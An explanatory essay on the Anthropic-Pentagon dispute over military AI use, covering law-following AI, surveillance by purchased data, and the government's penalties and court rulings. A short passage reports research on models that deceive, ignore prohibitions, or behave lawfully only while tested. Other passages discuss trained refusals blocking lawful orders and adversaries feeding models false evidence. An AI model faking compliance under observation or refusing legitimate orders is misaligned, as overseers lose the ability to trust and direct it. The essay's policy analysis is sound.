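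The law would have to treat an AI agent as something that can have duties. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest treating it as a "legal actor", which has duties but not the rights of a person. Courts could set aside decisions that came from a lawless agent. Congress could also require the government to run its agents only on chips that block uncertified agents, but nobody has yet built hardware for that purpose.

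Older proposals of this kind failed because statutes are hard to translate into computer code. Language models can read the statutes as written. In LegalBench, a set of tests from 2023, GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time, although the language models tested recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 percent of the time. Those models are old, so the figures are no guide to current ones. Developers have also taken some steps in this direction on their own. OpenAI's published rules require its models to comply with applicable laws, and an early version of the principles Anthropic used to train Claude steered it away from illegal activity. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that nobody knows how well the models follow these rules and principles.

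Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts much of the legal case for law-following AI but doubts that it can be engineered reliably. She points to experiments in which capable models deceived people or ignored prohibitions, and warns of "performative compliance", in which a model obeys the law while being tested and breaks it once oversight weakens. This doesn't seem to me a good enough reason to give up on the idea, since human recruits can also behave well only while someone is watching, but it does mean that a test before deployment can't prove a model will obey the law afterward.

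Even a model that tried to follow the law would need a way to determine what the law is. It could rely on its own reading, but O'Keefe and colleagues fear that it might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. It could predict what a court would decide, but many of the rules that bind the executive branch never come before a court. It could also defer to the President's lawyers, whose interpretations bind the executive branch. A model that did so in 2002 would have helped with brutal interrogations, because those lawyers advised that several of the methods did not amount to torture. The Justice Department withdrew a central memorandum behind that advice two years later.

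If the model does not defer to the President's lawyers, someone else gains the power they lose. A single trial judge whose ruling changed the behaviour of every government AI system would have far more influence than any judge has now. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. That would spread the power among more people, but a commander under fire needs an answer in seconds, and a panel takes longer than that to convene.

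Establishing the facts is as much of a problem as interpreting the law. An order to disable a bus is lawful if the bus is carrying enemy troops and murder if it is carrying a political candidate. A model on a classified network has mostly the information its users give it, so a dishonest commander could lie to it or divide the job into pieces that look harmless. Soldiers can be deceived in the same ways, but they can check what they are told by looking out of the window, talking to a friend in another unit or watching the news. An enemy could also exploit this weakness to make the model refuse a lawful order, by feeding it false evidence that the order was a crime.

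Finally, rulers can change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament, with the Communist deputies under arrest or in hiding and stormtroopers in the chamber, passed an act that let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself. A law-following model that judged the act valid would have enforced the decrees that followed. O'Keefe and colleagues barely discuss this case, though they acknowledge in a footnote that the law permits many immoral actions and sometimes requires them.

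Law-following AI is thus a better defence against an open coup than against legal repression. It also would not resolve part of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic objects to some surveillance that it believes current law may permit, and a model that followed only the law would carry it out. So the Pentagon could in principle accept such a model while insisting on every lawful use. The two sides would then argue about who decides what is lawful.

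More than forty scholars discussed these unresolved questions at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises the discussion without claiming a consensus. Governments could avoid the problem by keeping AI agents out of sensitive posts. O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of that, partly because a government may need AI to supervise other AI and foreign rivals may use such agents anyway.

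### Amodei's essay

On 26 January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of powerful AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei's central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He supports using AI against autocracies but considers autonomous weapons a more complicated case. He worries mainly that too few people could have their "fingers on the button".

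That worry goes beyond Anthropic's better-known objection about reliability. More reliable weapons would make it easier for a few people to use force without others' cooperation, since a commander could do without human crews more confidently.

Amodei has a stake in the argument. His company was selling to the Pentagon under a usage policy that the essay helps to justify, and a public that fears abuse of AI may think better of a vendor that imposes limits. The Decoder reports that some critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to hold back competitors, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, whose software helps the US immigration authorities track migrants. Neither criticism shows that the argument is wrong, and Davidson and colleagues had made a more detailed version of it the year before. The essay shows what Anthropic's leader was prepared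 to defend in public, but it adds little evidence that the danger is real.

### How much of the lost refusal a vendor can replace

A soldier who refuses has heard a particular order and can see at least some of the circumstances, whereas a vendor refuses through a usage policy set months earlier for broad categories of use. With a static model, the vendor may never learn what the customer did.

Trained refusals come closer to a soldier's refusal because they happen when the order is given. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through fifty people, each with a 5 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. If fifty copies of one model replace them, with the same 5 percent chance of refusing, and all respond in the same way, the chance is only 5 percent. But if the developer has trained the model to refuse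 such orders 99 percent of the time, the chance is 99 percent, higher than with the fifty people. These numbers are invented, and real soldiers influence one another and do not always stop a plan by refusing. But protection against unlawful orders could come to depend heavily on how a single model is trained, and on whoever controls that training.

A ruler can also look for another supplier. General Xu's superiors had to find officers who would lead his corps, and a government refused by one AI company has to find another that will agree, or adapt an open model. If the substitute is good enough, the refusal causes only some delay and publicity. Several companies refusing together would cause more of both, though the government can pressure each one separately.

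Vendors employ people who can leak or resign, as Google's staff did over Maven. These employees can object in place of some of the government staff whom AI replaces, but they know much less about individual operations.

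## July 2025 to February 2026: the demand for any lawful use and the case for government control

The Pentagon's first large contract with Anthropic left the company's usage policy in place. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. According to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025), the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model does a series of tasks with little direction. Anthropic's terms already barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon had not treated these terms as a security risk and had cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting.

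In August Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took over the Pentagon's AI work and read the vendors' contracts. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he found 25 pages of things he could not do, and that Anthropic's terms kept him from using Claude to plan strikes with missiles or bombs. He blamed Biden administration officials for signing such terms. Military use of Claude began under President Biden, but the July award came six months into President Trump's second term.

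That autumn the two sides began discussing GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to the department's three million personnel. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept two. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the platform opened in December. According to DefenseScoop, officials have used it for research, documents, spreadsheets and job descriptions. The argument about weapons and surveillance therefore grew out of talks over a platform used largely for office work.

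On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, extended the demand to every AI vendor. In the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), he wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wanted new models in service within 30 days of public release, and told staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what people intend.

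By 26 February, Hegseth had threatened Anthropic with penalties. That day, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to remove the company's two limits but accepted that the Pentagon could choose other contractors.

Officials and sympathetic commentators have defended the Pentagon's demand on four grounds: democratic legitimacy, legal responsibility, reliability in an emergency, and the precedent that one vendor's limits would set.

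### Elected officials and chief executives

Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Michael told reporters in February that Congress writes the laws, agencies turn them into regulations, and the department complies. He called it "not democratic" for any company to add policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, warned of a "corporatocracy" in which executives control foreign policy (Fortune, 2026).

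Luckey sells autonomous weapons to the Pentagon, so he has an interest in who sets the terms. But he identifies a real difficulty in a post quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. A vendor that allows autonomous weapons only for defence has to decide what counts as defence. Luckey asks whether defence includes protecting an asset during an offensive, or stationing a carrier group off a country that sees the ships as a threat. A company that settled such questions in a contract would be making some US foreign policy.

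One reply is that a seller can decline a sale without commanding anyone. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, accuses Luckey of using "believe in democracy" to mean both elected control of the armed forces and a duty on private citizens to work on whatever the government wants. Democracies need elected control but are wary of imposing such a duty. When Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon could still pursue the project with other companies. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors to choose from, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic held a veto.

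This reply rebuts the charge that Anthropic was usurping the government's authority, but it is weaker when the buyer has no substitute. In February 2026 Claude was the only AI model from a leading developer on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to CBS News' *What's behind the Anthropic-Pentagon feud*. Until another model arrived, Anthropic's terms limited what officials who kept to the contract could do with AI on those networks. A senior official said that xAI had agreed to classified use and that other companies were close, so the lack of alternatives would probably not last long.

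An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) makes the related complaint that Anthropic sought a lucrative contract and then regretted what the military did with it. But Anthropic's terms had included the two limits throughout. Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the administration accepted them in July 2025 and changed its own policy in January. The government was free to ask for new terms, but Anthropic did not break its word by preferring the old ones.

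Michael's appeal to Congress is also weaker than it sounds, because the "any lawful use" rule came from a secretary's memorandum and not from a statute. Annual defense acts contain some provisions on military AI, contrary to the blog Birchtree's claim that Congress has passed no laws on the subject, but none of them required vendors to sell without limits. Gruber (2026), a technology writer who thinks elected leaders should set defense policy, also remarks that Congress was absent from the dispute. Its absence doesn't help Anthropic much, because the president still commands the armed forces where Congress has not legislated, and a company has no public authority to fill the gap.

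Secrecy is a stronger objection to the argument from legitimacy, because voters cannot punish a decision they don't know about. From 2006 to 2013 the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, collected Americans' phone records in bulk under an interpretation of the Patriot Act that a secret court had approved. The government hid that interpretation from the public through two presidential elections. After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the details, a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it.

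Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery and sides with the Pentagon, concedes that one might have hoped phone companies would take a stand as Anthropic did. Those companies held records the NSA needed every day, so a refusal would have cut off its supply. Anthropic has much less to withhold once it has delivered a static model, and it cannot see how officials use it. Secrecy is a good reason not to trust elections as the only check on classified surveillance, but a vendor's usage policy compensates only a little for what voters cannot see.

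Wiblin adds that in a YouGov/Economist poll, Americans who backed AI companies' limits on what the military does with their products outnumbered those who would give it a free hand by almost two to one. The poll undercuts the claim that Anthropic was defying the public, though a poll does not give a company authority. His better point is that a defense secretary might welcome contractual limits as protection against a less scrupulous successor. The successor could renegotiate the contract, but only with people outside the department, who might object.

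Thompson shares Luckey's view of democracy, but his own argument is about power. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson takes the comparison literally. He argues that if AI matters as much as nuclear weapons, a private company that controls it is building a rival to the state, and no state will tolerate that. He concludes that if Anthropic does not accept a subordinate position, the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. The journalist Nilay Patel read this passage as a case for fascism, while Gruber read it as a case against corporate rule.

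Thompson's argument may be right as a prediction about governments, but Wiblin replies that it moves from what powerful people will do to what everyone else should accept. He also notes that officials who feared private companies as military rivals would have restrained the whole industry, whereas this administration punished one company. That company's competitors were offering the government looser terms, but those terms would not have made them less threatening as military rivals. Thompson gives less weight to a risk that also follows from his premise. If AI confers that much power, a president who already commands an army becomes more dangerous with unrestricted use of it.

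### Buying data instead of getting a warrant

The Pentagon's position depends on the law adequately limiting how the military uses AI. Michael said that the country has "a robust set of laws about surveillance" that have gone through the democratic process. Amodei answered that some mass surveillance, such as the government's purchase of personal data, is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI.

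A broker might sell location records for millions of phones, with an advertising number in place of each owner's name. But where a phone is at night and during the day probably shows where its owner lives and works, and a buyer can then use property records to find the name. A buyer who adds browsing history and a list of the phones present at a mosque, a clinic or a protest can infer the owner's beliefs, health and friendships, and may have acquired all these records legally.

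In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a suspect's location history from a phone company. The Court did not decide whether an agency may buy similar records from a broker. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read the ruling as requiring a warrant for purchased data. In January 2024 a senator published a letter in which the NSA acknowledged buying records of internet traffic within the United States. That April the House voted 219 to 199 for a bill requiring a warrant for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

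These episodes show that where no court has ruled, the executive's own lawyers decide what "any lawful use" allows, and their client is the agency that wants the data. An executive order and the department's manuals restrict intelligence collection on Americans, but the executive branch wrote those rules and can change them.

Until recently, the labour involved also protected people. The Defense Intelligence Agency said in 2021 that its staff had received permission to search American phone locations only five times in two and a half years. To use invented figures, if an analyst needs a working day to build one profile, a million profiles would occupy about 4,000 analysts for a year. If a model can build each profile for a dollar, all of them would cost a million dollars and need almost no staff. Thompson has this change in mind when he calls AI a "friction solvent". He writes that many apparent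 safeguards worked only because getting around them took effort, and that he understands why Anthropic's objection to surveillance resonates.

Michael replied, in Pirate Wires, that domestic surveillance was the business of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, not the Pentagon. That is true of most of the department, but the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency belong to it, and both have bought data of this kind. He also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy, since AI companies buy databases and collect text from the internet on a huge scale. The accusation has some force as a complaint about privacy, but people fear government surveillance largely because a government can arrest them, revoke their security clearances or put them on a watch list, and Anthropic can do none of these things.

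Anthropic's reply therefore rebuts the claim that existing law is enough, but it is a weaker argument for letting a vendor decide. "Mass" surveillance has no agreed threshold, and an agency looking for foreign spies may have good reason to search records that include many Americans. Amodei supports lawful counterintelligence, so someone would have to decide where that ends and mass surveillance begins. Even writers who disagree about the dispute want the public to make this decision. Thompson calls for new laws and stronger oversight, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argues that the country should at least have a chance to think about it first. A vendor's refusal can give the country that time if no equally capable vendor agrees to do the work in the meantime.

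### Who answers for a mistake

Military officers are legally responsible for the force they use. Under the laws of war, a commander can be tried for ordering an unlawful attack, or for failing to prevent crimes by subordinates that the commander knew or should have known about. A defense official told CBS News that when AI contributes to a mistaken strike, the Pentagon, as the end user, is responsible for legality. Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026) reports that Luckey credited the Pentagon with making sure that the chain of command, not a company, is responsible for the use of force.

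People who bear the blame for a decision should be able to make it. Suppose a commander asks a model to search drone video for an ambush, and the model declines because the request resembles something its developer trained it to refuse. The soldiers drive on and the enemy attacks them. The commander would face the inquiry, and the engineer whose training caused the refusal would probably never hear of it. Amodei accepts much of this argument. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

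Legal responsibility covers less than it appears to. On 29 August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, after the people directing it mistook an aid worker for a bomber. The Pentagon defended the strike until reporters showed that it had hit the wrong man. The Air Force's inspector general found errors but no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody. Whether a strike is lawful depends on what the attackers reasonably believed and what precautions they took, so a lawful strike may still have relied on a poor system.

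A use of AI can be lawful but unsafe. The law does require some safety, since attackers must take feasible precautions and may not knowingly use a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. But an official who sincerely believes that a model works can use it lawfully even if it fails. "Any lawful use" allows the Pentagon to try a model on a task that its developer thinks it cannot yet do, and Hegseth told officials in his memorandum to accept more risk of such failures in order to move faster.

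Many of the department's safety requirements are easier to change than statutes. Michael cited years of Pentagon regulations on autonomy as a reason why vendor limits were unnecessary. But the January memorandum listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and it directed Michael's office to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not found in a statute. The rules on autonomous weapons are in a directive rather than a statute. Nothing in the memorandum shows that the board would waive them, but the department's ability to suspend them gives a vendor some reason to doubt them as a safeguard.

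In an email of 15 January, which the district court quotes, Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's proposals came from understanding how its models behave and fail, not from "second-guessing" military expertise. Sharing that knowledge makes a commander's legal responsibility more meaningful and leaves the decision with the commander. If Anthropic warns a commander in writing that Claude often misidentifies targets, the commander will find it much harder to claim afterwards that relying on it was reasonable.

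Vendors' expert knowledge is a good reason not to leave safety to the law alone, but it more clearly supports a duty to disclose risks than a right to forbid uses. A ban is easiest to defend when the vendor has good evidence of a dangerous fault that the customer will not take seriously.

### Ninety seconds to intercept a missile

Michael also raised a concern about reliability at an event in February, saying that troops might get used to working with a model and then be "prevented from using it" in an urgent situation. The worry grew as the military came to depend on Claude. Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* that defense leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic had become and saw the risk of losing access.

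Michael illustrated the danger with a hypothetical attack in which hypersonic missiles are approaching, the military has 90 seconds to respond, and only an automated system can act in time. He says that Anthropic's representatives accepted this as a possible exception but wanted him to call each time he needed one. In a court declaration, he dated the conversation to 4 December 2025. A defense official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the hypothetical weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile and that the meeting took place in January.

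Anthropic called the claim that it wanted officials to seek permission "patently false" and said that every draft of its contract language allowed missile defence, according to *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). Michael says that 20 people in the room could confirm his account. No published recording shows who is right. The district court found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had tried to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policies. In both accounts, Anthropic was willing to allow missile defence in some form.

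If Anthropic had insisted on a telephone call, the demand would have been absurd, but it could not have stopped the interception. A copy of Claude on a Pentagon network runs without Anthropic's approval. An officer who used it without permission might have broken a contract, but the lawyers could have argued about that afterward. A model trained to refuse, however, might decline at the critical moment, and a live filter operated by the vendor might block the request. Michael's argument succeeds against trained refusals and live filters, but largely fails against a contract term on a static model.

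Contract terms can still matter long before an attack. A careful official will not design a missile shield around a model if the contract might prohibit that use. Michael was thinking of Golden Dome, a missile defence system that would place some interceptors in space. He wants AI to help distinguish warheads from decoys and choose weapons. Builders need to know years in advance what they may do, so a clear written exception would serve them better than a promise of flexibility.

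Michael objects to exceptions because, as he told Pirate Wires, he could not foresee every case for a department of three million people. An official told Semafor, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." The argument is persuasive against 25 pages of prohibitions, because each unexpected operation could require a new negotiation. It is less persuasive against the two prohibitions that remained in January, since a new kind of operation would normally fall outside both. The difficult cases are operations that might fall under one of the two, and Luckey's questions about defence and autonomy apply to those.

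The missile example also depends on the model working. Automated defences that predate language models have made fatal mistakes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aviators. A 90-second window that is too short to call a vendor may also be too short for a soldier to catch the machine's error. Amodei claims that today's models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without human involvement, and the need for speed is not evidence against that. He says that Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon make such systems more reliable and that the Pentagon did not accept. The department is also cautious about autonomy. Michael said in a podcast interview, according to an account published by The Republic, that the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy based on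 the risk.

Anthropic's knowledge of its models matters most in this part of the dispute. The company sees how they fail in training and in extensive civilian use, though it has less experience than the Pentagon with classified missions. But its expertise supports the limit on weapons much more than the limit on surveillance. The surveillance limit rests mainly on a view of what a democracy should permit, and Anthropic's engineers know no more about that than anyone else.

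Michael's fear also came from a question that an Anthropic executive asked Palantir after American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The operation had involved Claude through Palantir's software, and the executive asked how Claude had contributed. Michael says the question implied a threat to withdraw the software or add a guardrail, and that it put lives at risk. Anthropic denies raising any such concern. The record before the district court does not show what the executive was worried about. Neither side disputes that before the Pentagon imposed any penalties, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

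A commander who heard only that a supplier was asking about a recent raid could reasonably have been alarmed. But Anthropic could not have shut down the model it had already delivered, so any new guardrail would have had to come in a later version.

### A different set of limits from every vendor

Another argument for government control is that letting Anthropic set conditions would create a precedent for the other three vendors that won contracts in July 2025, whose conditions might differ. One vendor might let an intelligence officer use its model to plan a strike but not to track the target, while another might allow tracking but not planning. A vendor's future chief executive might object to border enforcement, or to operations in support of a particular ally. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said that the department would not let "ANY company" dictate its operational decisions,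 according to Common Dreams.

Armies have worked under conflicting restrictions before. In Afghanistan, NATO governments attached dozens of conditions to the use of their troops, and Germany kept most of its soldiers in the comparatively quiet north. Commanders complained that the restrictions made the war harder to fight, but they planned around them. This suggests that separate limits become more of a nuisance as they multiply, but that commanders can manage them if everyone states them in advance. However, elected governments set those conditions, so the comparison counters the practical objection but not the one about legitimacy.

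Anthropic's limits also reflect one company's particular choices. Its ban on mass surveillance covers Americans but not foreigners. Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, points out that this distinction has long worried US allies. She argues that usage policies are a poor substitute for public rules because companies and officials negotiate them in private. A legislature might also have excluded foreigners, but it would have had to defend the choice in public.

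Wei and Shu offer the most systematic version of the worry about suppliers. They describe five ways in which a vendor can shape military decisions without any formal authority:

- writing restrictions into the model or its terms of service;
- changing the model's behaviour through updates;
- using the possibility of withdrawal as leverage;
- keeping information that the customer would need to explain a refusal;
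- becoming so convenient that staff adapt their own standards to what the product does well.

A vendor that improves its model for civilian customers may unintentionally change how the model ranks threats for a military customer.

Wei and Shu propose making the models replaceable. State-owned software would sit between the models and the people who act on their output. It would choose a model for each task, record which version it used, apply the state's restrictions and require a human to approve any important action. If one supplier withdrew, the military would switch to another or continue with reduced capability. Their test for any system is whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, ended its service or failed certification.

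A military that passed this test could tolerate much disagreement among its vendors. So although the paper makes a strong case for state control over military decisions, it does not show that every supplier must accept "any lawful use". Hegseth's memorandum also supports this view, because it orders programme managers to build systems from parts that another company can replace. If such a system had existed in January 2026, the Pentagon could have kept Claude for most work and given the two contested uses to another company.

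Replacing a model would probably be harder than it looks in the diagram. Two models can answer the same prompt differently, so staff would have to retest their procedures after each switch, and Wei and Shu report no test of how long that would take. Their design also does nothing about misuse by the state, and a supplier's refusal protects people less when the supplier is easier to replace.

Uniform terms create a different risk. If every contract permits any lawful use, a single opinion from the government's lawyers can make all of the models available for an abusive purpose at once, and the public may not learn of the opinion for years. When vendors set different usage policies, an official with such a purpose may have to find a vendor that allows it or break a contract.

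## February to summer 2026: how the government answered a refusal, and what other vendors accepted

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February 2026, after Michael and Amodei had spent nearly three months exchanging emails and draft contract language. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took its account of the meeting from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and noted that the government did not dispute it. According to Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and did not describe the model as unsafe or insecure. He ended the meeting by giving the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to all lawful uses.

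Hegseth threatened Anthropic with one of two penalties if it refused. He could designate the company a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other federal agency. Or he could use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The company said it was not walking away from the talks, but that the Pentagon's latest contract language "made virtually no progress" on the two contested uses, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told reporters he was "deeply disturbed" by accounts of the Pentagon "working to bully a leading U.S. company" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

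### Two threats that contradict each other

The Defense Production Act of 1950, passed early in the Korean War, lets the President require a company to accept national defence contracts and fill them before its other orders. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime. In 2020 President Trump invoked the Act to make General Motors build ventilators for COVID-19 patients.

It is unclear whether the act could have settled a dispute over terms of use. Its regulations generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of its regular terms, and that it did not supply a model without trained refusals. The government could have replied that Anthropic already tailored Claude for military customers. Nobody tested these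 arguments, because the administration chose to exclude Anthropic instead.

Forcing Anthropic to comply would also have achieved less than it seems. An order to drop the usage policy would have changed only the contract, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy. To remove trained refusals, the government would have needed Anthropic's engineers to train another model against their will, and would then have had to check that model for any refusals they had left in.

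In his statement of 26 February, Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treats Anthropic as a security risk and the other treats Claude as essential to national security. Both can be true to some extent, since a country can depend on a supplier it distrusts, as Germany depended on Russian gas. But that dependence is part of the danger, which is a reason to find another supplier quickly. Forcing a distrusted company to train the next model would give it a motive and an opportunity to hide restrictions in the model, which is what the Pentagon said it feared. The threats make more sense as bargaining, since either one would have made refusing more harmful to Anthropic.

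### The orders of 27 February to 5 March

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that time.

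In a post at 5:14 p.m., Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), in which four technology trade associations backed the company. He also announced that no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

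Civilian agencies obeyed within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on a platform that other agencies use. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The agency that oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac ended all use of Anthropic's products, though it had no obvious stake in the dispute over autonomous weapons. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury followed the next Monday.

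The formal paperwork came later. On 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk, and Hegseth made the designation the next day. Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, each citing a different statute. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days and to write the prohibition into current and future contracts.

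The two statutes differ in scope. The first, Section 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used in intelligence, military command and weapons. The second, Section 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers nearly all information technology, including cloud services, and TechNet notes that an exclusion under it applies to anything a contractor uses to perform the affected contract. In August a district court struck down the designation under Section 3252, and in September a federal appeals court upheld the one under Section 4713, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

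### Ending a contract and isolating a company

Hegseth's post went much further than either designation. Suppose a company makes landing gear for fighter jets and airliners, and its staff use Claude to answer emails from airlines. If the Pentagon ends its own contract with Anthropic, the company can keep using Claude as before. If the Pentagon also excludes Anthropic from military procurement, the company has to keep Claude out of the fighter work covered by the exclusion, but it can still use Claude for the airlines. Under Hegseth's post, the company would have had to stop using Claude entirely or give up its Pentagon work.

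Amazon and Google would have faced the same choice. Both invest in Anthropic, supply it with computing power, and do business with the military. Read literally, the post barred them from any further dealings with Anthropic, which could have left Anthropic without enough computers to run Claude for anyone.

The government's lawyers conceded in court that no statute allowed this part of the order. They also read the Section 3252 designation narrowly, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes notes by law firms. Under that reading, a contractor could keep using Claude for commercial customers and other federal agencies. It could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told it to stop.

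But Hegseth did not withdraw his post, and the government's lawyers would not agree to an injunction against it. The district court pointed out that the Pentagon could quietly enforce the order by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. Such retaliation would be hard to prove, so even a company whose lawyers considered the order void had a reason to obey it.

Anthropic's executives estimated that the full set of measures would cut the company's revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

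These estimates assume that all the measures stayed in force. The district court suspended most of them on 26 March, and the General Services Administration restored Anthropic's products on 3 April. The government cited reports of Anthropic's growing revenue in April and June as evidence that the company had suffered no real stigma. The court gave those reports little weight because they described a period when the injunction was protecting the company. The cost of complete isolation is therefore unknown.

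The dispute also hurt other companies. TechNet and the other associations describe cancelled contracts, frozen partnerships, and members who spent weeks working out what the posts required and whether they had to rebuild products that contained Claude. The associations were arguing for Anthropic's side, and their members fear similar treatment, but the confusion is plausible because the government's position in court differed so much from Hegseth's post. The Pentagon later asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products. A law firm's note, Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, advises contractors that they need not remove the products or certify anything until a contracting officer directs them to in writing. Steptoe reports that the Pentagon did tell certain contractors to remove the products from some systems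 and deliverables.

Replacing Claude was also difficult for the military. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, whose software carries Claude on classified networks, said that installing a different model is simple, but getting security approval for it and rebuilding the work that staff had organised around Claude is slow. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes "months and months and months". She also worried that staff who had learned to catch Claude's typical mistakes would at first trust the new model too much, even though it would make different mistakes. The Pentagon declined to discuss the details of the transition.

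Kahn also said that the Pentagon was using Claude much like a chatbot, to summarise information, and had not connected it to anything that could fire a weapon. So, by her account, the Pentagon was not then using Claude for one of the two purposes that ended the relationship.

### Whether the Pentagon merely changed supplier

Defenders of the Pentagon can describe this as a purchase that fell through, in which one seller refused the Pentagon's terms and others accepted them. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had the right to choose its contractors. The district court, which ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. The appeals court's majority went further and concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the Section 4713 exclusion, and that its public advocacy had played no part.

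This account explains why the Pentagon ended the contract, but not why the government took the other measures. A buyer changing suppliers doesn't need to make a mortgage regulator change too, or forbid other companies from trading with the old supplier. The Pentagon could also have made an orderly change, because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

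The appeals court's finding also gives other vendors more to fear. If Hegseth excluded Anthropic because of its public statements, another vendor could hope to escape the same treatment by refusing privately, but that would not protect it if refusing the term was enough. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* similarly says that the government may now be able to use the 2018 act against American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

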